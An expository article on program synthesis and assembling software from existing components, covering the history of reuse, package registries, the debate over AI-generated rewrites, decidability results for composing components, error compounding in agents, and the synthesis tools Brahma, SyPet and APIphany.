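# Automatic program synthesis and AI systems that assemble software from existing parts

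## Building software from existing parts: terms and history

Program synthesis is the automatic construction of a program from a specification, which is a statement of what the program should do. The specification can be a logical formula, a type signature (the kinds of data that go in and come out), a few examples, a set of tests or a paragraph of ordinary English. For decades, synthesis systems were search algorithms that produced short pieces of code. Now language models do most program synthesis, and a single request can yield thousands of lines.

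Existing code already does much of what a new program needs, such as reading files, drawing charts and sending mail, and its users have usually run into its worst bugs. An AI system can build a program from such existing pieces, called components, or write all the code itself. Programmers have argued since the 1960s about when to reuse code and when to write it. For most of that time, both sides assumed that writing code was slow and expensive, but language models have weakened that assumption.

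### One task, four ways

A small firm might record its sales in a spreadsheet, in several currencies. The owner wants a program that reads the file every Monday, converts the amounts to euros and emails a chart to her accountant.

Programmers usually build software from existing parts by importing, which means writing a program that calls existing libraries. A library is a body of ready-made code that other programs can call, and its API (application programming interface) is the set of functions they can call, with their inputs and outputs. For example, a Python program that looks up exchange rates for the rows of a spreadsheet and emails a chart can use pandas to read the spreadsheet, matplotlib to draw the chart, and a module that comes with the language to send the email. The exchange rates come from an online service, which also has an API but runs its code on somebody else's computer.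 The programmer writes perhaps twenty lines, called glue code, to pass the data between libraries, look up the rates and attach the chart to the email. The external packages that the finished program needs in order to run are its dependencies. Programmers download them from a package registry, a public store such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript, and many of those packages have dependencies of their own.

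If the firm already has a script that emails a chart of stock levels, the system can adapt it by copying it, changing the column names and adding the currency conversion. The copied code adds no outside package to keep up with, but the firm must now maintain the copy, and later bug fixes to the original will not reach it.

A language model can also do the job directly by invoking tools, which means running existing programs and services while it works. It opens the spreadsheet with a converter, queries the currency service, runs a plotting program and sends the result. The accountant gets her chart, but she may have no program to run again the following Monday. Krueger (1992), in *Software Reuse*, would not have counted this as reuse, because he limited the term to using existing software to build a new system and excluded merely running it.

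In practice, these ways of using existing parts are mixed, because the systems that write most AI-generated software also run tools. A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop until a task is done. The harness is the software around the model that gives it those tools and runs the loop. Given the owner's request, an agent might run a command to inspect the spreadsheet, import pandas to read it and copy the mailing code from the older script.

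Finally, the system can write everything afresh. A modern spreadsheet file is a compressed archive of marked-up text, so the program would have to unpack it, work out which cells hold dates, compute the pixels of the chart and implement the protocol that mail servers use. Writing a function that available code already provides is called rewriting. Rewriting is never complete, because the program still needs an existing programming language and operating system, and it must get today's exchange rate from an outside source. Krueger counted even the programming language as reuse, since every loop or conditional stands for a pattern of low-level instructions that somebody once worked out by hand.

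### What a passing test establishes

However the system builds the program, somebody has to test whether it works, usually by running it on an input with a known answer and comparing the results. Suppose the test file has three rows, in dollars, pounds and euros, and the program gets the total right. This shows that the program handles those three rows, but not what it would do with an empty cell, a refund, or a sale on a Sunday for which no bank published a rate.

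AI-written code can pass its tests and still be wrong, and two 2026 papers measured how often this happens. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, and it credits a patch (a proposed code change) if it passes hidden tests. For every issue, *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) adds a formal specification that covers all inputs. For a histogram whose axis did not stretch to fit the whole chart, the bug report describes the symptom in a few sentences, while the specification requires a box that contains every point and touches the outermost one on each side. About a quarter of the patches by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 that passed every hidden test still violated the specification on some input. *SWE-ABS* (2026) used harder tests instead of proofs and found that 19.78% of the patches previously counted as solved were wrong. *Engineering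 Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends treating a passing patch as a hypothesis about correctness, which seems about right.

Formal verification, a machine-checked proof that a program meets a specification, closes part of the gap because the proof covers every input the specification allows. It cannot show that the specification matches what somebody wanted, a limit that Ma and colleagues acknowledge for their own benchmark. If the owner meant the exchange rate on the day of each sale but the specification uses Monday's rate, a verified program will send her accountant the wrong chart every week. Good tests of each component also don't establish that the whole program works, since two parts can pass their own tests and still rest on conflicting assumptions.

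### From a catalogue of parts to the package registry

The idea of building software from standard parts dates fairly exactly to October 1968, when Douglas McIlroy of Bell Telephone Laboratories gave a talk at a NATO conference on software engineering in Garmisch, Germany. In *Mass Produced Software Components*, McIlroy (1969) compared programmers to crofters (small tenant farmers) facing an industrialised hardware business. He complained that programmers starting on a compiler asked what table mechanism to build, never which one to use. Bell had about 100 general-purpose machines from a dozen manufacturers, and its staff wrote much the same supporting software for each.

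McIlroy wanted an industry that sold software components from a catalogue. Buyers would choose a routine by its precision, robustness, generality and speed, and then treat it as a black box. His example was the sine function, which would need 300 routines to cover every combination of ten levels of precision, two ways of representing numbers, five ranges of input and three degrees of error checking. A company that wrote them one at a time would go broke, so his plan for reuse included programs that would generate the routines from a few models with adjustable parameters.

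McIlroy's audience raised objections that are still relevant. Endres asked who would bear the cost and maintain the result. Bemer doubted the catalogue because nobody had a vocabulary good enough to search it with. Gill hoped for a computerised catalogue that one could converse with, but McIlroy thought online searching might be premature. The most radical objection came from d'Agapeyeff, who saw no reason to use small ready-made parts at all. He said a programmer needs a description he can understand, because coding it into his own system takes very little time and lets him add his own nuances.

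By 1992 the components industry had still not developed. Krueger surveyed what researchers had tried and concluded that reuse had failed to become standard practice, although hardly anyone disputed its benefits. He attributed the failure to the effort reuse takes. A programmer has to find a part, understand it, adapt it and connect it to everything else, and all this must take less effort than writing the part from scratch. He called the effort of getting from the idea of a system to a running one "cognitive distance", and said that it was an intuition and had no units.

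Finding a part was a burden even in modest collections. The IMSL mathematics library needed about 1,200 pages to describe roughly 900 routines. Understanding a part was easy only when a single word was enough to describe it, as "sine" is for anyone who has studied mathematics at school. Otherwise, a precise description could be as hard to read as the code. Adapting a part by editing its source meant learning its lowest-level details, and earlier testing no longer gave assurance that the part worked. Connecting parts could be trivial or awkward. In Unix, a user can "pipe" a program that lists who is logged in, one name per line, into a program that counts lines, creating a new program that counts users. Connecting parts with richer interfaces leads to name clashes and worse problems.

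Krueger also gave an arithmetical argument for why general libraries stay incomplete. A language with ten kinds of statement allows ten possible one-line components and 10ᴺ components of N lines, which is a million at six lines. Longer components save more work, but each fits fewer jobs, so a library needs more of them to be useful, and someone has to choose the few that will matter. One author who set out to cover 11 basic data structures ended up with 501 components.

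Reuse then quickly became ordinary. Russ Cox, who worked on dependency support for the Go programming language, attributes the change to the dependency manager, a program that downloads and installs packages automatically (*Our Software Dependency Problem*, 2019). Installing a library had once taken an afternoon, so only large libraries were worth the trouble. People began to publish tiny ones after dependency managers reduced installation to one command. By January 2019, npm held more than 750,000 packages, and 30% of them depended, directly or through other packages, on one that contained a single short function.

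Automation had removed the work of fetching and installing a part but not the work of understanding it, which many developers skipped. "We are trusting more code with less justification for doing so," Cox wrote. In March 2016 the developer of left-pad, a package with an eight-line function body, deleted it from npm. This broke the builds of most users of Node.js, the JavaScript platform that npm serves, and many of them had never heard of left-pad.

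### From proofs to language models

Research on automatic programming developed over the same period, mostly separately. *Program Synthesis* (Gulwani, Polozov and Singh, 2017) describes early systems that grew out of automated theorem provers. The user supplied a complete logical specification, the prover constructed a proof of it, and the system extracted a program from the proof, so the program was correct by construction. However, writing the complete specification often turned out to be as complicated as writing the program.

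So researchers tried lighter specifications, such as examples, which are easy to give but very ambiguous. FlashFill, a feature of Microsoft Excel, infers a text transformation from one or two examples. If the only example is "John Smith" becoming "Smith, J.", millions of the programs it can express may fit, and most of them would do something the user doesn't want on the next row. Another system, Sketch, had the programmer write a partial program with holes, which the machine filled in.

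All these methods search, and the number of candidate programs grows exponentially with program length. The best program-shortening tool that Gulwani and colleagues knew of could explore a space of 10⁷⁹ programs, but finding an expert's version of MD5, a standard function for fingerprinting data, would have required searching a space of 10⁵⁹⁴³. Component-based synthesis reduces the search by looking for a combination of given components, since three library calls may replace several hundred statements.

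A language model avoids the explicit search. Having learned from a great deal of existing code, it predicts a program from a description in ordinary language and guesses whatever the description leaves open. As late as 2017, Gulwani and colleagues wrote that synthesis rarely applied to projects of industrial size. In January 2026 the developer Drew Breunig released whenwords, a library that turns timestamps into phrases like "3 hours ago" but contains no code. According to *All You Need is Specs?* (Breunig, 2026), it consists of a specification of about 500 lines, 125 test cases and a short prompt to paste into a coding agent. Such a library is more or less what D'Agapeyeff had asked for in 1968. Claude produced a working version at the first attempt in every language Breunig tried, including Ruby, Rust and Bash.

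### The case for assembly

Breunig himself would use generated software for little beyond small utilities. He points out that the database SQLite has 51,445 tests, and says he would not build on a version that an agent generated from a specification. If every customer has a different generated copy, a supplier can hardly reproduce anyone's bug, and a specification change that fixes one copy may break another.

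Andrew Nesbitt, a developer who writes about package management, argues in *will ai make package managers redundant* (2026) that the code is the least valuable thing in a package. He locates the value in years of bug reports from people who hit a strange proxy server or a rare timing fault, and writes, "You can't prompt your way into a decade of production bug reports." A mature library does much that its author never thought to specify. Maintenance is also shared. When a maintainer repairs a security flaw, thousands of projects can get the repair by updating a version number, whereas code that an agent generated for one project has no other users to find its faults. Registries also provide governance by removing malware and settling disputes over names. For example, npm restored left-pad after its author withdrew it.

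Nesbitt criticizes a proposal to replace packages with a registry of prompts, from which each developer would generate code on demand. He argues that this would recreate a package manager, but a worse one. A prompt for a web client would have to cover redirects, timeouts and encryption on every platform, and it would need tests. Improved prompts would need version numbers, and prompts that relied on one another would need a way to declare which versions are compatible.

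Other writers emphasize maintenance. In *With AI, it's Cheap to Reinvent. But, Maintenance doesn't go away*, Swanson (2026) argues that agents have made code easier to generate but no easier to maintain, and that a first draft lacks details that mature libraries acquired over years, such as how long to wait before retrying a failed request. The blog post *The 'Million AI Monkeys' Hypothesis & Real-World Projects* describes an AI-built remake of the web framework Next.js, made for the internet company Cloudflare. The remake contained security holes, including some of the same ones the original project had already fixed.

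### The case for writing afresh

Armin Ronacher, a long-standing author of open-source libraries, describes how the same maintenance affects developers who use other people's packages. His example in Ronacher (2025), *Build It Yourself*, is terminal_size, a Rust package that finds the width and height of a text window. The system functions underneath it have barely changed in decades, yet the package has had 26 releases and pulls in three or four other packages, which also keep changing. A version he wrote for himself ten years earlier still works without a single update. He considers the old objection that writing such code takes too long out of date, because an AI tool can produce a version with no dependencies faster than he can work out how to use somebody else's.

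This camp cares about fit as much as upkeep. In *Building My Own Tools Instead of Reusing*, a developer finds it quicker, for small applications, to iterate with an agent towards exactly what he wants than to read another person's code and adjust to that person's decisions. Some library authors agree, even about their own work. Nolan Lawson's blob-util, which provides helper functions for handling binary data in JavaScript, still gets more than five million downloads a week. In *The fate of "small" open source*, Lawson (2025) expects that most developers would now happily have a model generate such functions, and says the era of small libraries is over. He regrets that people who no longer need to look for a library won't read its documentation, which he had written to teach them how the language works.

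Singla and Davis (2026), of Purdue University, make the fullest scholarly version of the case in *Software Supply Chains are Dead*. They argue that projects adopt whole packages to use a small part of them, and take on every update, vulnerability and further dependency as well. They had needed to convert mathematical notation into the format that Microsoft Office uses. The existing converters would have required licence checks and a bulkier server, so they asked Claude to write one. In an hour, Claude wrote a library of 1,400 lines, with 1,500 lines of tests, and it worked on their sample files at the first try.

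To test whether this generalises, Singla and Davis had an agent remove nine JavaScript packages from projects that used them, 20 projects for each package, and write local code for only the functions that each project called. Of the 64,634 automated checks that passed before the change, 64,477 still passed afterwards, and nothing broke in 166 of the 180 cases. The checks were the projects' own, so the researchers acknowledge that a replacement could still fail on inputs that no test covers. They recommend the method for functionality that is narrow, stable and well tested. Ronacher sets a similar limit, as he does not want to write his own graphics library or his own implementation of the protocols that carry the web.

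## What theory says about composing components

Programmers argue about reuse mostly from experience, but part of the question is mathematical. In *Synthesis from Component Libraries* (2009), Lustig and Vardi asked whether an algorithm, given a library and an exact specification, can always find a combination of components that meets the specification or establish that there is none. Earlier research on the same kind of specification had assumed that the machine builds everything from scratch, which hardly anyone does in practice. They found that the answer depends on how the components connect.

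### Components as machines

In Lustig and Vardi's model, a component is a transducer, a machine with a finite number of states. At each step it reads an input symbol, moves to a state determined by that symbol and its current state, and emits the output symbol assigned to the new state. The machine can run forever, so the model suits software that keeps responding to outside input, such as a mail server, better than a program that computes one answer and stops.

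The specification is a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators about time to ordinary logic. G means "at every moment from now on" and F means "now or at some later moment". For the firm with the sales spreadsheet, a specification might be

G (file → F email)

which means that whenever a sales file arrives, an email goes out sooner or later. A system satisfies the formula only if it does so for every endless sequence of inputs that the world could send it. Even so, a program that emailed the accountant every second would satisfy this one, and it would take more formulas to rule that out.

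### Pipelines, and why no algorithm handles them all

In data-flow composition, the output of one component becomes the input of another, as in a Unix pipe. Lustig and Vardi studied the simplest arrangement, a single pipeline that can use each component any number of times. They proved that whether some pipeline satisfies a given formula is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer correctly for every library and every formula. The problem remains undecidable even when either the formula or the library is fixed.

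The proof uses Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which read and write symbols on an unlimited tape of cells. No algorithm can tell, for every Turing machine and input, whether the machine will ever accept the input. A pipeline can check a written record of what a Turing machine did, which is enough for the proof. It can't imitate the machine itself, because information moves through a pipeline in only one direction.

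The pipeline's input is a stream of symbols that may or may not be a true record of the machine's run, written as successive snapshots of the tape. Each component checks one cell. A cell's contents in the next snapshot depend only on the current contents of that cell and its two neighbours, so the component can compute what should come next. If the stream contains something else, the component sends a "junk" signal down the pipeline, and if the record shows the machine accepting, it sends an "accept" signal. A component that receives either signal outputs "ok" if the machine never visited the component's own cell. Because of this condition, a pipeline too short to cover the used part of the tape cannot approve the record.

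The specification is F ok. If the machine accepts its input, it does so after using only finitely many cells, so a long enough pipeline will output "ok" on every possible stream. If the machine never accepts, the true record of its run contains no error and no acceptance, so no pipeline of any length outputs "ok" on it. An algorithm that decided whether a suitable pipeline exists would therefore also decide whether the Turing machine accepts, which is impossible.

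For a builder, this means that no general method can tell whether a working pipeline exists. Checking one given pipeline against a formula always produces an answer, as Lustig and Vardi mention in a footnote. So the builder can try every pipeline of one component, then of two, then of three, and will eventually reach a working one if there is one. If there is none, the search goes on forever.

### Passing control

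In control-flow composition, only one component has control at a time. *Synthesis from Probabilistic Components* (Lustig, Nain and Vardi, 2014) gives the example of a phone's map application, which calls the location service, then a web API for the map images, then a graphics library to draw them. Each component has several exits, and the builder chooses which component runs next after each exit. Programmers do much the same when they write code that calls g if a function returns 1 and h if it returns 2.

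Here an algorithm does exist, but the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete. The worst-case running time grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, roughly like 2 to the power 2ⁿ for a formula of length n, and no algorithm can avoid such growth. That function is 65,536 when n is 4, about four billion when n is 5 and more than 10¹⁹ when n is 6. The running time is only polynomial in the size of the library, so a large library is much easier to handle than a long specification. LTL synthesis from scratch is also 2EXPTIME-complete, so using a library doesn't change the problem's complexity class.

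The two kinds of composition differ in how much memory the combined system has. Ten components with ten states each have 10¹⁰ joint states when they run side by side in a pipeline. If they take turns, the system has only 100 states, because only one component is active at a time. The undecidability proof depends on the combined memory of components running side by side, where each extra component tracks one more cell.

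Lustig and Vardi also allow for glue code. A builder can add "atomic" components to the library, each of which does a single step, and use them to connect the larger ones. If the library contains every possible atomic component, any system can be built from those alone, and the problem becomes synthesis from scratch again. They suggest including only the atomic components that handle signals under the system's direct control, so that the system still relies on the larger components for its main work.

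Lustig and Vardi's algorithm needs only a summary of each component, not its code. The summary describes how the component, between taking control and leaving by each exit, can affect progress towards satisfying the specification. They propose that suppliers publish these summaries, which would be a precise version of McIlroy's black box. But each summary applies to only one specification, so a supplier would have to compute a new one for every buyer with different needs.

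Ordinary library calls fit neither model exactly, because a normal program passes data and control at once. In the control-flow model, a component always starts from its initial state when it receives control, so one component could not pass a table of sales figures to the next. Control also moves from component to component without ever returning to a caller. *Synthesis from Recursive-Components Libraries* (2011) addresses this second limitation by extending the work to recursive components.

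### Components that sometimes fail

Lustig and colleagues extended the control-flow model to components that behave partly at random, aiming to build reliable systems from unreliable parts. They required the whole system to satisfy its specification with probability 1 and proved that an algorithm can decide whether this is possible.

A composition can meet a requirement with probability 1 even if its components sometimes fail. Suppose a currency service fails on one request in ten, independently each time, and leaves by a separate exit when it fails. If the composition returns control to the service after each failure, the chance of k failures in a row is 0.1ᵏ, which approaches zero as k grows, so every request gets a reply with probability 1. This works only if the failure is visible, because the composition can detect which exit a component took but not what happened inside it. If a wrong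 rate leaves by the same exit as a right one, the same component must come next in both cases.

Chatterjee, Doyen and Vardi proved in *The Complexity of Synthesis from Probabilistic Components* (2015) that a lower target, such as success with probability 0.99, can be harder to analyze than probability 1. When the specification is an automaton, a separate machine that monitors the system's output, deciding whether probability 1 is achievable takes exponential time in the worst case, but whether a threshold such as 0.99 is achievable is undecidable. Roughly, this is because a threshold depends on exactly how likely events are, while success with probability 1 depends only on which events are possible. If the requirement is attached directly to the states of the components instead, the threshold problem becomes decidable too.

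### Counting the combinations

A pipeline problem becomes decidable once the builder sets a maximum number of components, because a finite library then allows only finitely many pipelines and an algorithm can check them all. In *Bounded Synthesis* (2007), Schewe and Finkbeiner used a related idea for systems whose parts run separately, where unrestricted synthesis is also undecidable in general. They limited the number of states in the solution, which turned the search into a satisfiability problem (deciding whether some setting of true-or-false variables makes a logical formula true). A failed search rules out only solutions within the limit, so the builder then raises the limit and tries again.

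A finite set of possible programs can still be too large to search. A library with 1,000 methods allows 1,000⁵, or 10¹⁵, sequences of five calls. A computer that tested a million sequences per second would need about 32 years to test them all. Types rule out most of these sequences, because a method that expects a date can't accept a chart. If types leave ten candidates at each step, 10⁵ sequences remain, and the same computer can test them in a tenth of a second.

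These figures count only the order of the calls. If every method takes two inputs, and each input can be the original data or any earlier result, each sequence of five calls can be wired in 14,400 ways, which raises the untyped total to about 1.4 × 10¹⁹. Types would rule out many of those wirings too.

Components shorten the program, and types reduce the choices at each step. With Krueger's ten kinds of statement, a program of 100 statements has 10¹⁰⁰ possible forms. If five library calls can do the same job, with 1,000 choices for each call, there are 10¹⁵ candidates. Types then cut the choices for each call to ten, which leaves 10⁵. But the number of candidates still grows exponentially with the number of calls, and a typed search for a chain of 15 calls has 10¹⁵ candidates again. A sequence whose types fit can also be incorrect, so the builder still has to check the remaining candidates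 against the specification.

### How small error rates multiply

If a chosen combination has 100 parts, each right with probability 0.99, and faults occur independently, the probability that all are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), which proposes using consensus to make agents more reliable, starts from this calculation and extends it to 1,000 steps, where the chance of success is 0.004%.

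*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) emphasizes an encouraging consequence of the same formula, which is that a small gain in per-step accuracy can make the feasible task much longer. If each step succeeds with probability 0.99, the chance of complete success falls below one half after 69 steps. At 0.999, it takes 693 steps.

Checking can have the same effect as better parts. If a check catches 90% of faults and every repair succeeds, the fault rate per part drops from 0.01 to 0.001, and the chance that all 100 parts work rises to about 0.90. That chance is sensitive to both the detection rate and the repair rate. If only half the repairs succeed, it is about 0.58.

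Five library calls that are each right with probability 0.99 all work with probability about 0.95, which also seems to favour assembly. This assumes that a system is as likely to call a large component correctly as to write a small function correctly, which only measurement can establish.

### Whether errors are independent

The figure of 0.37 depends heavily on the parts failing independently. Suppose instead that the only possible fault is in a date library that all 100 parts use, and that the library is wrong with probability 0.01. Then the parts fail together or not at all, and the whole program works with probability 0.99. If faults never coincide, exactly one of the 100 parts is always broken and the program never works. Each part is right with probability 0.99 in all three cases, so testing parts one at a time can't distinguish them.

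Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) at Postman, a company that makes API tools, tested the assumption directly in *APIFlow-Bench*. They gave 19 language models jobs in simulated online services, such as renewing an expired login and then fetching a reading, both individually and in chains of up to 20. The models passed 92.9% of the single jobs. Multiplying each model's success rates for the single jobs predicts that 41.4% of the 20-job chains should succeed, but 74.4% did.

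That gap probably overstates how far the errors depart from independence. The researchers graded a chain only on its final result and the earlier steps that result depended on, so a model could get other steps wrong, or skip them, and still pass. The median successful run made only 14 calls for its 20 nominal jobs. The 74.4% also leaves out two simulated services in which no model passed many of the longer chains, and including them lowers it to 60.9%.

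Still, the failures are too concentrated to look like a small fixed risk at every step. Of the 219 failed runs behind the 74.4% figure, 169 put the simulated service into the right final state but then gave a wrong or incomplete answer, and 167 of those came from two of the nine services. Wan and colleagues conclude that a longer chain mainly makes a model more likely to encounter the particular job it can't do.

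An error can also make later errors more likely, which makes long tasks harder than the formula predicts. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) collects the evidence. In the clearest experiment, from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, researchers gave models the knowledge and plan they needed, then inserted wrong answers into the record of the models' earlier work. The models' later accuracy fell. In an older coding agent built on GPT-4, 90.5% of edits eventually succeeded, but only 57.2% did after a failed edit. This is weaker evidence, because a difficult file could cause both the first failure and the next.

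How much this matters depends on how often agents correct errors. Wang and colleagues use a model with illustrative probabilities, in which a clean run picks up an error with probability 0.03 per step and an uncorrected error becomes fatal with probability 0.05 per step. Without recovery, about a tenth of runs survive 100 steps. If the agent corrects an existing error with probability 0.25 per step, about six tenths survive. They also examined 95 real failed runs, using Claude to annotate them. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. Because the sample includes only failed runs, it can't show how often agents recover.

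The calculation above assumes that a check catches 90% of faults, and this assumption needs the same scrutiny. In one experiment that Wang and colleagues cite, agents flagged 91% of faults when a tool returned an explicit error, but only 59% when it returned a plausible wrong value. If a check catches 59% of faults and every caught fault is repaired, the probability that all 100 parts work falls from 0.90 to 0.66. Checkers often rely on the same information as the worker, which makes them likely to miss the same faults.

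Repeating a step and taking the most common answer has a similar limit. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) distinguishes errors that vary between attempts from gaps in knowledge, which voting can't fix because they recur in every attempt. Arithmetic slips seem to be mostly the kind that varies. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), a model worked through MD5, a fingerprinting function, in a chain of 196 dependent steps, with repeated attempts at the basic operations to make the arithmetic reliable. With 99% reliability per step and no checking, a chain of that length would succeed about 14% of the time.

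### What the worst case leaves open

Undecidability means that no single algorithm handles every library and every formula, but a particular job may still be easy. Lustig and Vardi's proof uses a library built specifically to check the records of a Turing machine, which ordinary tasks such as emailing a chart don't require. Likewise, 2EXPTIME-completeness means that some formulas take an enormous amount of time to solve, but a typical request might take far less. Finding out how often real tasks are hard requires collecting real tasks and trying them.

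The theory is too optimistic in one respect, because it assumes that components have finitely many states. Under that assumption, an algorithm can always check whether a finished combination satisfies its formula. Ordinary programming languages put no such limit on a program's memory, and without that limit even this check is undecidable in general.

The theorems also start from a formula, and none of them covers how to get that formula from the paragraph of English that the owner of the sales spreadsheet would start with.

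Systems that only have to pass tests face an easier problem. Suppose there is a single test with an input of 20 binary symbols. Each component in a pipeline turns 20 symbols into another 20, so there are only 2²⁰, or about a million, possible results. A builder who keeps a list of the results reached so far will eventually find one that passes or run out of new ones. The same argument works for any finite set of tests, so the pipeline problem becomes decidable even with no limit on the pipeline's length. However, passing the 20-symbol test does not guarantee that the pipeline will handle the 21st symbol of a longer input correctly.

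## Algorithms that search a library for a working program

Tools for component-based synthesis can assemble programs from real libraries in seconds because they solve a more limited problem than Lustig and Vardi's. They look for short programs, and most stop at the first one that passes a few tests. They differ mainly in the description they need of each component, which can be a logical formula, a type signature or a log of past calls.

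### Wiring components with a constraint solver

*Synthesis of Loop-free Programs* (Gulwani, Jha and colleagues, 2011) presents Brahma, a tool that needs the fullest descriptions of the program and its components. The user supplies a logical formula for the desired program and one for each component, and Brahma searches for a way to connect the components that satisfies the program's formula.

The paper's running example is a program that turns the rightmost 1 in a row of bits into a 0, so that 01100 becomes 01000. Bits are the ones and zeros in which a computer stores a number. The program uses two components. One subtracts one from a number, and the other, bitwise AND, takes two rows and outputs a 1 only where both have a 1. Subtracting one from 01100 gives 01011, and the AND of 01100 and 01011 is 01000. This method works for every number, but few people would think of it.

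Each component appears exactly once, so the program has two lines. Five whole numbers describe it completely. Two give the line number of each component. The other three give the source of each component input, with 0 for the original number and 1 or 2 for the result of that line. Two components can't share a line, and every input must come from somewhere earlier. Six settings of the five numbers satisfy these rules. Two of them are correct programs, which differ only in the order of the AND's inputs.

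Brahma passes the rules and the formulas to an SMT solver instead of listing the six. An SMT solver is a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true, including formulas that involve arithmetic. It can't easily find a wiring that is right for every input, so Brahma has it alternate between two easier problems. The solver first looks for a wiring that is right on a few test inputs, then for an input on which that wiring goes wrong.

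Suppose the first test input is 00000, which the program should leave unchanged. A wiring that takes the AND of the original number with itself passes, because it never changes anything. The solver then finds a counterexample, such as 01100, and Brahma adds it to the test inputs. Only the two correct wirings give the right output for both inputs, so the solver proposes one of them next and then finds no counterexample. Since that search covers every input, finding none proves that the program meets the formula.

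As the number of components increases, the number of possible wirings grows exponentially, but the size of the formula grows only quadratically. The solver still has to search the exponentially many wirings, but engineers have spent years making solvers fast on the cases that come up in practice.

Gulwani and colleagues tried Brahma on 25 bit-manipulation puzzles from the book *Hacker's Delight* and two arithmetic problems, and it solved all 27. The puzzles took between one second and 46 minutes, and the slowest required a 16-line program. Brahma needed at most 14 rounds of proposal and counterexample. AHA, a rival tool that enumerates combinations, was faster on most of the two- and three-line programs but failed to finish 12 of the 25 puzzles within an hour, and Sketch failed to finish nine.

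The user must specify in advance how many copies of each component the program may use. A standard set of 12 components was enough for the first 17 puzzles, and the researchers added others by hand for the rest. When the set was too small, Brahma usually reported within 100 seconds that no program could be built from it, so a user could add a component and try again. A slow, obvious program can serve as the formula for a fast one, which makes the formula easier to write.

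Jha and colleagues (2010) had developed a method that needs no formula for the goal, only a person or system that can supply the right output for any given input, such as an existing program whose code has been scrambled beyond reading. The solver looks for two wirings that match every answer so far but differ on some new input, then gets the right output for that input. When no such pair is left, all the remaining wirings behave alike. As Gulwani and colleagues acknowledge, the result may be wrong, since there is no formula to check it against. If the library lacks a necessary component, for example, the remaining wiring can fit every answer and still fail on other inputs.

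### Types as places in a net

Few libraries come with logical formulas, but in languages such as Java every method has a type signature. *Component-Based Synthesis for Complex APIs* (Feng, Martins and colleagues, 2017) presents SyPet, a tool that works from those signatures. The user provides the signature of the method she wants and one or more tests for it. Earlier tools typically handled 5 to 20 components, while SyPet searches libraries with thousands.

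SyPet searches a library using a Petri net, a diagram made of places, which hold tokens, and transitions, which move them. In SyPet's net, each type is a place and each method is a transition. A token in a place stands for a value of that type available to the program. A transition can fire only if the places that feed it hold enough tokens. When it fires, it removes those tokens and puts a new one in the place for its output type.

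Suppose a library has three methods. One creates an empty point, setX sets the point's horizontal coordinate, and setY sets its vertical coordinate. The user wants a method that takes two whole numbers, x and y, and returns a point. The net starts with two tokens in the place for whole numbers. It must end with one token in the place for points and none in the place for whole numbers, because a leftover token there would mean the program had ignored part of its input.

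Firing a transition uses up its tokens, yet a program can use the same value many times, so SyPet adds special transitions that copy a token. This program uses its point three times (once in each setter and once when it returns the point), so it needs two extra copies:

| Step | Whole numbers | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 0 |
| Create an empty point | 2 | 1 |
| Copy the point twice | 2 | 3 |
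| Call setX | 1 | 2 |
| Call setY | 0 | 1 |

The path gives the order of the calls but not their arguments, so SyPet writes it as a program with blanks, in which setX and setY each take an unknown whole number. The program must use both x and y, which leaves two ways to fill the blanks. A constraint solver finds these one at a time, and SyPet runs each completed program on the user's tests. If every program fails, SyPet searches the Petri net for another path.

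Other paths reach the same final tokens, such as one that calls setX twice and never calls setY. In all, eight programs create one point and call two setters. Two of them are correct, since the order of the setters doesn't matter. The other six fail a test with x = 3 and y = 5. If the test used 4 for both x and y, the two programs that swap the coordinates would also pass.

Real libraries offer far more paths. In one of the paper's examples, a programmer wants to rotate a shape about a point using a Java geometry library with 725 methods. More than 3.1 million programs with three library calls fit the signature. SyPet produced a correct six-line program in two seconds, after generating 226 candidates.

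Feng and colleagues collected 30 such tasks from programmers' forums and public code, covering six libraries with between 751 and 9,578 methods each. SyPet solved all 30. With a limit of 30 minutes per task, the rival tool CodeHint solved 13, and InSynth, which was designed to complete single lines, solved one. Feng and colleagues report an average time of 2.33 seconds for SyPet, but this is a geometric mean, which gives less weight to slow cases. The ordinary mean is about 18 seconds. Finding a program that counts the days between two dates in a given time zone took almost three minutes, because hundreds of call sequences fitted its signature.

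SyPet also had some help from the researchers, who told it which libraries to search. They started each task with one test, read the resulting program and added another test if the program did the wrong thing. No task needed more than three tests, but a user who can't judge the code wouldn't know when to add one.

### Finer types for web services

Type signatures are much less useful for web services, which send most of their data as text. *Type-Directed Program Synthesis for RESTful APIs* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2022) takes its main example from the messaging service Slack, whose API had 174 methods. A programmer wants to use a channel's name to find the email addresses of everybody in it. This takes three methods, which list the channels, list the members of a channel and look up a user's details. In Slack's published description of the API, a channel name, a user's identifier and an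 email address all have the same type, String, so a search for programs that turn a String into a list of Strings would return far too many.

The tool APIphany infers finer types from a log of calls to the service. It first gives every text field its own type, then merges the types of any two fields that contain the same value. In the Slack log, the code UJ5RHEG4S appeared as the creator of a channel, as the identifier of a user and as the input to the method that looks users up. APIphany therefore gave the three fields the same type, so a program can pass a channel's creator to the look-up method but not a channel's name. With these types, the programmer can ask for a program that takes a channel name and returns a list of email addresses.

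The search uses a Petri net much like SyPet's. The second method returns a list of identifiers, but the third accepts only one. APIphany first finds a sequence of calls without distinguishing lists from single items. It then inserts a loop wherever a list is passed to a method that expects a single item.

APIphany replays answers from the log to simulate running its candidates, then ranks them by what they return. It can't test them on the live services, because a trial run might post messages or delete accounts, and services limit how often anyone may call them. One wrong candidate for the Slack task found the email address of the channel's creator. It ran without errors, but it dropped down the ranking because it always returned a single address when the programmer had asked for a list. The correct program was the 25,230th that the search produced, and the replay moved it up to fifth.

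Guo and colleagues tested APIphany on 32 tasks taken from forum questions and public code that used Slack or the payment services Stripe and Square. It found the correct program for 29 of them within its limit of 150 seconds. The median time was 1.3 seconds and the mean was 17.8. Without the finer types, it solved only four tasks.

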